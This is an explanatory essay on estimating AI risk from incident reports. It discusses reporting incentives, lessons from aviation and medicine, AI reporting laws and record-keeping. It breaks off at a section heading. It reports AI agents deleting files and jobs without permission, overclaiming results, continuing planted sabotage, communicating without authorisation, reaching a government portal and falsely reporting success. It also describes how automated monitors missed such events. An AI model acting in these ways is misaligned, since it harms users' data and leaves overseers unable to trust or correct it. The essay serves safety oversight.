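# Turning frontline reports of AI misbehaviour into risk estimates

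## What frontline observations are, and why counting them does not measure risk

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, but they learn much of what they know about misbehaviour later, often from people who weren't looking for it. For example, a customer might see a coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files on its own, delete a folder nobody asked it to touch. An engineer at the developer might find that a model has overstated the result of an experiment. A frontline observation is something that a person or an automated monitor close to a model's use noticed about its behaviour, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It becomes a report once somebody records it and passes it on.

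Developers need these reports to judge how dangerous their models are, and some publish their judgements. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes situation. It moved the rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is hard to work out how far a handful of events should move such a rating, because that depends on how many similar events nobody saw and how badly any of them could have ended.

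### Who notices what

Red teamers, whom a developer hires or invites to attack a model, find the worst behaviour that a determined person can provoke, but they learn little about how often it arises unprovoked. Outside testers who build their own scenarios face a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an external partner asked an early version to continue an AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as its predecessor to continue the sabotage. Because the partner had planted the first bad steps, this result does not show what the model does in ordinary work.

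Employees who use a model all day learn which failures to expect. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview tasks lasting hours or days and came to expect vulnerable code and overclaimed research results, so they had a reason to check for them. But their work is mostly software and research, and Anthropic concedes that internal use may be too uniform to bring out behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. Users give models a much wider range of tasks, but many see only the end product and cannot tell a model's error from their own. Support staff hear about failures from users, and mainly about those that caused the user harm.

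Automated monitors are programs, often language models themselves, that scan logs of what agents did and flag suspicious actions. They can scan more logs than people could read, but they can also raise more flags than people can review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a monitor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands its coding agent produced for most employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. After a second model had filtered and summarised them, a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Monitors have not replaced human observers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

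### Incidents, near misses and risk

Those observers use different terms, and so do the institutions that collect their findings. Sidhu and colleagues show that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm". The same failure can therefore appear in one record but not in another.

Here, an incident is an event where a model's behaviour caused harm or broke a rule that guards against harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. An agent that wipes a customer's database has caused an incident. If a permission check blocks the command, or a typo in the file path means that nothing is deleted, the event is a near miss. Both events belong to the same failure mode, which is a distinct way a model misbehaves.

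Even after the terms are defined, someone has to decide what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. The choice of what to count can change the total severalfold. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars that had generated 565 media reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would have made the total more than seven times as high.

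Risk combines likelihood and severity. Estimating likelihood requires dividing the number of events by exposure, the amount of use in which the behaviour could have occurred, such as miles driven or agent sessions run. Estimating severity requires examining the events themselves. Twenty deletions of temporary files may matter less than one deletion of the only copy of a company's accounts, but a simple count treats every deletion the same.

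### From an observation to an investigation

Anthropic's April update describes how the company collects and handles observations of strange model behaviour. Users report some cases by pressing a thumbs-down button in the app, sending an email or posting on social media. Staff find others when they review the model's code or research output. The rest come from a monitoring pipeline, in which a first stage flags exchanges and a second stage discards most of the flags. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. When strange behaviour turns up by any of these routes, someone posts it on the company's internal Slack, and staff there decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

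A major problem can get a task force, but staff are less likely to look into failures that are rare and have no clear path to serious harm. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the cases investigated thoroughly are a selected group. Anthropic adds that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model.

Observations can be lost before they reach a person, as two incidents in the update show. In both, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrated on the routes to catastrophe that the company worries about most. Somebody must have found the two deletions another way, since Anthropic knows about them. A count of cases that reached staff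 would omit any similar incident that the pipeline dropped and nobody found by other means.

Outsiders know little about how the route works at other companies. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear channel for reporting. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any. OpenAI told the institute, though, that it had internal response plans with thresholds for escalation.

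### Four factors behind every count

Abraham and colleagues argue that a raw count of AI incidents mixes up three things: how often harmful events occur per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people observe and report the events. It helps to split the last of these in two, because noticing and reporting fail for different reasons. That gives an identity:

**expected reports = exposure × true rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported once noticed**

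The number of real events is the number of sessions multiplied by the share in which the behaviour occurs. People notice a fraction of those events and report a fraction of the ones they notice.

*Exposure* is the easiest factor for a developer to measure, since it can count its own sessions. Outsiders often have to estimate it. Abraham and colleagues had official mileage records for self-driving cars in California, but for deepfakes they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular software projects. A developer still has to count only the sessions where the misbehaviour was possible. When measuring exposure for file deletion, for example, it should exclude sessions where the agent had no permission to delete files.

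The *true rate* is how often the behaviour occurs per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone sees it. People who ask whether a model has got worse usually want to know this rate. It can change with a new model version, or when the same model gets harder tasks or wider permissions.

The *chance of being noticed* depends on how visible the damage is and who is looking. An engineer notices a missing project folder within minutes, but a missing log file may go unnoticed for months. Monitors also miss some activity. In April 2026, Anthropic's monitors covered most agent use inside the company, but only a minority of the use in sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers train and test agents.

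The *chance of being reported once noticed* depends on how much effort reporting takes and what the reporter expects to result. People can also notice something without recognising its importance. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated it as significant, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public only later.

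Multiplying the last two factors gives a source's detection rate, the share of real events that are noticed and recorded. Under-reporting is the gap between the events that happened and those that people reported.

The identity treats every report as describing a real and separate event, an assumption that somebody has to check. It also uses averages, and a detection rate averaged over all deletions will probably be too low for disastrous ones and too high for trivial ones.

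### An invented example

Suppose a developer has agents that sometimes delete data without permission. In one quarter, the developer runs 2,000,000 internal agent sessions, and staff file 24 reports of unauthorised deletion, up from 12 the quarter before. Doubling any one of the four factors, with the other three unchanged, would double the expected number of reports, so the increase alone doesn't show that the agents have become twice as dangerous.

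| Factor that doubled | How it could have happened | Actual deletions | Deletions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Agents ran 1,000,000 sessions in the earlier quarter | Doubled | Unchanged |
| True rate | A new model version deletes files more readily | Doubled | Doubled |
| Chance of being noticed | A new screen lists every file an agent removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Chance of being reported | A one-click form replaced a long questionnaire | Unchanged | Unchanged |

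Only a higher true rate means that the agents behave worse. With greater exposure, twice as many deletions still took place, but the developer should respond differently, because retraining the model would be an odd response to a growing workload. In the last two cases, no additional files were deleted, and the developer only knows more than it did before.

The factors can also move in opposite directions. If the true rate halved while staff became four times as likely to report what they saw, the count would double, and the developer might withdraw a model that was an improvement. A steady count is not reassuring either, because deletions could have doubled while tired staff reported half as large a share of them.

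Report counts also vary by chance, which is why the identity is written in terms of *expected* reports. If nothing had changed between the quarters, and each of the 36 reports was equally likely to fall in either one, a split at least as uneven as 12 and 24 would still occur about one time in fifteen.

If all 24 reports are genuine and describe separate events, the developer can conclude only that unauthorised deletion happened at least 12 times per million sessions. The upper limit is unknown. There were 48 deletions in the quarter if staff notice and report half of them, but 2,400 if they notice and report one in a hundred.

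### The same puzzle in aviation

Aviation has had this difficulty for decades, despite far better records. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other frontline staff voluntarily send in confidential accounts of events they thought unsafe. *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify these accounts.

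The New York Times analysed this database in 2023 and found about 300 accounts of near collisions involving commercial airlines in the latest 12 months, more than double the number a decade earlier. Jalopnik's *Planes Are Constantly Almost Hitting Each Other* reprints a passage in which the newspaper says it could not establish whether flying had become more dangerous or people had become more willing to report. The FAA replied in *Close Calls and the New York Times* (2023) that US carriers had flown more passengers since 2009 than there are people in the world, without a fatal crash. That strong record does not settle whether the risk had risen, because crashes are so rare that near misses could double years before the crash figures showed it.

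The FAA advises against using these reports to establish trends. Some staff have never heard of the reporting system, motives for reporting differ between professions, and people consider how serious an event seemed before deciding whether to report it. The reports also vary in accuracy. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for finding hazards and accident precursors, which are events that would have led to serious harm if the remaining safeguards had also failed.

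That advice is consistent because the two uses need different evidence. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish single-incident analysis, which reconstructs what happened in one event and why, from cross-incident analysis, which looks for patterns across many. One well-documented deletion can show that an agent is capable of it and which permission check failed, regardless of how many other deletions went unreported. Comparing quarters, models or companies requires cross-incident analysis, where all four factors matter.

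Several fields have developed methods for drawing conclusions from reports like these. Drug-safety surveillance collects reports of harm from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale, and looks for reactions reported more often with one drug than with others. In near-miss reporting, staff describe events that could have caused harm but didn't, so that their organisation can fix a weakness before anyone is hurt. Software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In precursor analysis, which comes from nuclear power, engineers take an event in which some of a plant's safeguards failed and calculate how likely the rest were to fail too.

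## Why people report or stay silent, and how reporting systems change that

Whether people report what they notice depends largely on how reporting would affect them. A red teamer may earn money for reporting a dangerous behaviour, while an engineer who reports the same behaviour a week before a launch may face a delayed product and annoyed colleagues. Their records of the same model can therefore differ greatly even if both are honest.

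A developer can't remove these incentives entirely, but it can work out whether each one increases or reduces reporting. It then knows whether a count is probably too high or too low, and where else in its data to look for unreported events.

### What each group gains and loses

| Reporter | Reason to report | Reason to stay silent | Likely bias in the record | Where the bias shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
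| Red teamers | Money or praise for severe findings | Minor findings earn little | Too many dramatic failures, with inflated severity | Severity ratings fall when a second person repeats the test |
| Support staff | A customer or colleague needs help | Escalation keeps a ticket open, and managers count closed tickets | Model failures filed as user error or routine repairs | Reopened tickets and restored backups outnumber reports |
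| Employees | They want the product to work and do no harm | A late launch, cheaper shares, friction with colleagues | Too few reports, especially before a launch | Logs contain events that nobody reported |
| Users | They want their data back, or want to warn others | Effort, and doubt about whom to tell | Visible harm dominates, with bursts after news stories | Reports jump while logs stay flat, and many concern old events |
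| Companies | Legal duties, a name for openness | Lawsuits, fines, bad press | Few records that mention harm | Courts or journalists uncover events missing from the files |

The entries for red teamers and support staff are inferences from how companies pay and judge them, not measurements. For support staff, suppose an employee of the invented developer whose agents sometimes delete data asks the internal help desk to restore a folder that an agent removed. The technician restores it from a backup in ten minutes and closes the ticket as "file recovery". Passing the case to the safety team would have kept the ticket open for days. The company now has a record of the deletion, but nobody studying agents will look under that heading. Comparing restored backups with the 24 deletion reports that staff filed would show that some deletions went unreported.

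Users tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who'd had trouble with a product. These consumers told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A company that offers an AI app may have built it on another company's model, and the model's developer may then never hear about the problem.

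News coverage, by contrast, increases reporting. If a story spreads about an agent that wiped a database, users who ignored a similar loss months earlier may now report it, and the count rises although the agent hasn't changed. This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or reward rather than more events.

Companies have a legal reason to keep quiet. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains it, drawing on eight years of running the AI Incident Database. Someone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and a court can order the company to hand over any account of what went wrong that could help them do so. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor says many companies do collect "incident analogues" such as complaints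 and bug reports, without calling them harms or incidents. But Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms afraid of litigation deliberately keep less documentation, and an outsider could easily take the lack of records as a sign that the product is safe.

### How much goes unreported

In medicine, researchers can measure under-reporting by searching for drug reactions themselves and checking which ones anyone reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached the official reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

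Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme.

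Other records are much more complete. The same review cites an Australian hospital where staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US get reported. So even for events that are hard to overlook, the reported share can range from 4% to 91%, depending on the place and the system.

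Borrowing a correction factor from another field is therefore risky. If the invented developer assumed that its staff report deletions at the rates typical of the drug studies, between 2% and 18%, its 24 reports would imply anywhere from about 130 to 1,200 deletions. There is also no particular reason to think that software engineers report problems at the same rates as doctors.

### Not knowing, not bothering and being afraid

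García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies, mostly surveys, of why health workers don't report adverse drug reactions. In 56 of the studies, staff lacked knowledge: they didn't recognise a reaction, didn't know how to report it, or believed only serious ones needed reporting. Lack of time, motivation or interest came up in 55. Fear of a lawsuit was less common, appearing in 19, and lack of feedback appeared in only six.

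Those figures are counts of studies. On average, about 38% of respondents gave reasons of the first kind, 33% cited a lack of time or motivation, and 20% worried about the law. None of the studies described the people who didn't respond, and one had a response rate of only 16%. People who don't bother to file reports probably don't bother to answer surveys either, so these surveys may understate how often inertia keeps people from reporting.

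The OpenAI team that saw agents communicating without authorisation but did not escalate it as significant may have had this kind of problem. It can happen even when nobody is afraid to report. A short list of behaviours to report and a form that takes a minute to fill in might help more than a whistleblower policy. Training also helps, but García-Abeijon and colleagues found that its effect on reporting wears off, and they recommend repeating it.

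Fear discourages reporting more where managers punish mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units that rated their nurse managers higher had more detected drug errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors. Investigators followed eight units in two hospitals for six months, reading patients' charts every day, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units.

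Edmondson's explanation is that staff in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. In support of this, the correlation between errors and how well the manager coached staff was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures or the survey answers, ranked the units by openness and arrived at nearly the same order.

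Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson concedes that the data can't separate the errors people made from the errors people found. Still, if a developer ranks its teams by number of reports, the team with the fewest may be the one where people are most afraid to speak up.

A larger study of punishment, *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013), surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters anonymously in their classrooms. Of those approached, 85% took part. On sites that disciplined workers for getting injured, 17 of 70 apprentices (24%) said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% on other sites.

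The effect of bonuses for a low injury count is less clear. US government auditors found little definitive research on whether they lead workers to hide injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2012), though some of the experts they interviewed suspected that they do. One carpenter described crews hiding injuries to collect a bonus at 100 days, but among the carpenters surveyed, reporting was about 20% more common on sites that rewarded individuals or crews. Perhaps well-run sites both pay bonuses and encourage reports, but the survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish whether this explains the difference.

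Paying people for the reports themselves has a clearer effect. In the year before Duke University Hospital introduced a payment, its trainee doctors filed 74 of the hospital's 16,498 safety reports. The hospital then offered them about $200 a year for filing at least two. They filed 1,288 in the first year and similar numbers in the next two, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Financial incentive boosts patient safety reporting by medical trainees*. At another teaching hospital, Scott, Weimer and English (2011) combined a retirement benefit worth 1.5% of salary with an education campaign, and reporting rose 5.6-fold. Cook-Richardson, Addo and Kim (2022), in *Show me the money, I'll show you my complications*, also found that physicians and physician assistants reported more once their hospital paid them to.

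Reports from Duke's trainees rose to 17 times their earlier level in a year. Accidents cannot have risen that much, so nearly all of the increase must come from the incentive to report. The extra reports are useful for learning about hazards, but they can't be compared with earlier years' figures. The target of two reports may also have changed what people report, since some may file whatever they can to reach it. A developer that starts rewarding reports should treat the figures from before and after as two separate series.

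### What staff at AI companies say

The evidence on AI developers' own employees is much weaker. It comes mostly from interviews, campaigners and the press.

*Call on AI companies*, a campaign post urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. These worries are plausible, but the campaigners chose the quotations, and the interviews don't establish how common such views are. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. Neither source estimates how many observations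 go unreported as a result.

OpenAI used to make departing employees sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. It dropped the policy after an outcry in 2024. According to The Information, it has since updated its rules for handling whistleblowers, as Anthropic had already done. Both companies had also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that had campaigned for better internal reporting channels.

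A company can have reporting channels and still lack one that suits what an employee has seen. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three for its staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns, and a channel for breaches of the company's safety policy. Only the last is explicitly anonymous, so an engineer who is uneasy about an agent's behaviour but can't point to a broken commitment might have to raise it under their own name. Contractors may be worse off. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies had to state whether contractors and former staff have fewer channels, a narrower range of reportable issues or weaker protection against retaliation. Any such limits could affect outside red teamers, who may work on contract.

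Some people do take their concerns outside the company. AIWI examined six publicly named whistleblowers and found that all six first tried internal channels, and that some change at the company followed in each case. That success rate is probably misleading, because people who gave up after the internal attempt never became known as whistleblowers. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of both companies worried that some models were too dangerous to release.

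AIWI is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University about what stops people from speaking up, open to staff at six large AI companies. The survey may provide better data, but because it relies on volunteers, it may attract those with the strongest feelings.

### How the aviation system works

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System to a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on their approach to Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots.

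The FAA asked NASA to run one. Take a pilot who has accidentally flown below an assigned altitude.

1. The pilot sends an account to NASA, which has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. This removes the worry that reporting means confessing to the regulator.
2. A safety analyst at NASA reads the account and strips out whatever could identify the pilot. NASA also returns the slip bearing the pilot's name, with a date stamp. Employers and colleagues can learn from the event without learning whose it was, and the pilot has proof of having filed.
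3. If the FAA discovers the mistake by another route, it can still rule that the pilot broke a regulation. But under its circular AC 00-46F it waives the fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot has had no violation in the past five years, and the report went in within ten days. A pilot who has slipped up now has a selfish reason to write it down, and soon.
4. Crimes and accidents get no such protection. The rule that bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, 14 CFR 91.25, leaves both out. Otherwise somebody could sabotage an aircraft and file a form to escape punishment.
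5. NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix the hazard and publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter, so that reporters can see that somebody reads what they write.

The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received 2.3 million so far. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts. Reports also contributed to changes such as the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical points of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can show how many crashes the system has prevented.

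It is also hard to say which of the five features leads people to report. On legal protection, Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not demand the reports, but people don't always do what they say they would. On anonymity, Wei and Heim cite research showing that fear of reprisal persists even when only the reporter knows who filed.

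The American railway regulator set up a similar confidential programme, which NASA also operates. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they considered it ineffective. Independence and confidentiality were evidently not enough to keep companies involved. Wei and Heim attribute much of aviation's success to the FAA involving airlines and other interested parties early in the design. They doubt that AI developers would take part as readily, because the companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

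### Why a poor measure can still be a good alarm

The standard objection to voluntary reporting systems is that nobody can calculate a rate from them, and the FAA accepts this about its own. For example, NASA's figures for February 2026 show that airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that pilots encounter 18 times as many hazards.

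The usual reply is that finding a hazard doesn't require a rate, only one good report. A little arithmetic supports it. Suppose staff report just 6% of unauthorised deletions, and whether one gets reported has no bearing on the next. After *n* deletions, the chance that the developer has heard of at least one is:

**1 − 0.94ⁿ**

After 50 deletions, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. If staff report only 1% of deletions, it is about 40%. So a reporting system that misses nearly all incidents can still reveal a common problem fairly soon.

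One weakness of this reply is delay. At a 6% reporting rate, around 17 deletions will occur on average before the first report arrives. García-Abeijon and colleagues consider voluntary reports one of the best ways to discover rare and unexpected reactions to medicines, but point out that more patients suffer while the warning signs build up. The arithmetic also fails when nobody sees a whole class of events. If agents delete log files that nobody reads, a thousand deletions will produce no reports.

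A reporting system that accepts near misses gathers reports faster, because near misses are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. In a hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents had caused major harm and 82% had caused none.

A middle position is to use reports to estimate the trend in incidents but not their number. If staff report the same small share of deletions every quarter, a doubling in reports still means roughly a doubling in deletions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to estimate trends from public sources, since a constant bias largely cancels out, and estimates exposure separately. The approach seems sound as long as the bias stays constant, but a new reporting form, a reward or a widely read news story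 is enough to change it.

### When the law requires a report

Governments can simply order companies to report. That changes the incentives, though not always in the way the law intends.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices its designers make: whether the goal is learning or accountability; who reports to whom; which types of incident the system covers (safety, rights or security); how far a danger must have developed before anyone reports it; whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory; who may know the reporter's identity; and what happens after a report, from sharing lessons to imposing penalties.

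The first choice in designing a reporting system is whether it is for learning or accountability, and this constrains most of the other choices. Learning depends on getting as many candid accounts as possible, so systems built for it tend to be voluntary and lenient. Accountability requires names and consequences. Few systems manage both, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for the two purposes.

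The new AI laws mostly serve accountability. Mengesha and colleagues summarise their scope. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the American reporting deadlines, and the European ones are in Articles 55 and 73 of the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days | Investigate serious events, but read "catastrophic" narrowly |
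| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same | 72 hours | Report before the cause is clear, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that provide the models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Tell the EU AI Office promptly, but dispute whether the harm was serious |
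| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, where those rules apply | Providers and, in some cases, deployers | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Trace the cause quickly, but dispute whether the AI was responsible |

The last column is partly conjecture, since these laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Older reporting duties give some idea of what to expect. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by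 13.1%.

Carmakers behaved similarly when the US road-safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the issues the regulator had identified.

Reporting therefore depends heavily on how the threshold is worded, and the AI thresholds exclude most of what this kind of monitoring needs. The invented developer would not have to tell California about 24 unauthorised deletions that did no catastrophic damage. The EU's definition also excludes near misses, which gives a company with a borderline case a strong incentive to describe it as one.

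A 72-hour deadline gives a company enough time to learn that an agent has broken into another company's network, but perhaps not why. Wei and Heim suggest that a phased reporting duty may suit severe AI incidents, with a brief notice first and the findings of the investigation later. The EU Act allows an incomplete first report. Short deadlines don't help if a company is slow to recognise an incident, because they are counted from when it finds out.

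Outsiders may see little of what companies file. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither American law requires the reports to be public, and that the EU's two reporting routes lead to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish the reports. China requires providers of generative AI to give ordinary users a way to report problems. In the US, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would begin to build a federal reporting system. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where companies are used to sharing information and the politics are easier, and to add other kinds of harm later.

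### What reaches a public database

People outside AI companies who want to study AI failures will probably start with a public collection such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An event appears in either only if several people pass it on.

For an incident to enter a public database, somebody outside the developer must first learn that it happened and realise that an AI system was involved. That is easy when a chatbot insults a customer, but hard when a model rejects a loan application without any sign that it was involved. A journalist must then decide that the story is worth writing. The OECD's monitor searches the web for such stories automatically, whereas the AI Incident Database depends on people to submit them. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society. Finally, editors decide whether the event fits their definition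 of an incident and whether it should have its own entry.

Each step favours sudden, dramatic harms that made the news in English. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these databases over-represent such harms and under-represent slow or diffuse ones. The databases can still warn one company about a mistake that another has already made, which is why McGregor started his, but they are much less suited to counting incidents.

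Mengesha and colleagues ran into this when they looked for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of these entries described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of which used figures OpenAI had released about its own users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold. The larger jump came more from new information about existing use than from any change in the chatbots that the entries could reveal.

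All 24 deletion reports at the invented developer would stop at the first step, because no outsider knows about them. If the same agent then deleted a customer's files and the customer told a newspaper, the database would gain one entry, and readers could easily assume it was the first such incident.

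## Sorting reports and finding the patterns worth investigating

Reports of misbehaviour reach a developer in many forms. To compare them, the developer has to put them into one format, merge those that describe the same event and label what happened in each. It can then check whether a new model version attracts an unusual share of complaints about, say, deleted files.

### What each record needs

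Public records of AI failures lack much of what an investigator would want. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. They couldn't establish which tools the agent had access to in any of these events. In 390 cases, the sources gave no information about whether a safeguard had worked. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, another public collection, had a field for the application's version or the incident's severity.

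A developer can do better because it has its own logs. The invented developer might keep this record after an agent deleted a customer's files.

| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | New version, with the latest file tool | Comparing versions |
| Tools and permissions | Could run commands and delete anything on a shared drive | Judging how much worse it could have been |
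| Task | "Free up space"; possible without touching project files | Separating bad behaviour from impossible requests |
| What happened | Deleted a project folder, then reported success | Coding behaviour and severity |
| What stopped it | Nothing; support staff restored a backup | Finding out which safeguards work |
| Source | Support ticket | Comparing like with like |
| What prompted the report | Customer had read about a similar loss | Spotting stimulated reporting |
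| Dates | Of the event, its discovery and the report | Plotting trends by when events happened |

A report needs more than the model's name, because the same model can behave differently with new instructions or tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the exact versions of the model and the system around it, and keeping a change log for each new model version. A template by Sidhu and colleagues also has fields for how autonomously the system was working and which human or organisational factors may have contributed.

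The fields for the task and for what stopped the agent are easy to fill in badly. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of agents that went beyond their approved limits. Nine left it unclear whether the agent could have finished its task within those limits, and five omitted whether it tried to stop. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command. The model then tried to give up seven more times. A form that recorded only whether the agent stopped would make it look as if the model never tried to, so Bouke recommends recording whether a way to stop existed and whether the agent used it.

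The date an incident happened matters because discovery can take months. In another of Bouke's cases, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. Plotting incidents by disclosure date would place this one three months late, possibly under a different model version.

Recording the source of each report prevents false comparisons between groups of reports. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants that act only when a user asks. This gap partly reflects where the records came from. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness, and such work rarely hurts anyone. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents came from real failures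 and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted their full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the share of records involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

### Merging reports of the same event

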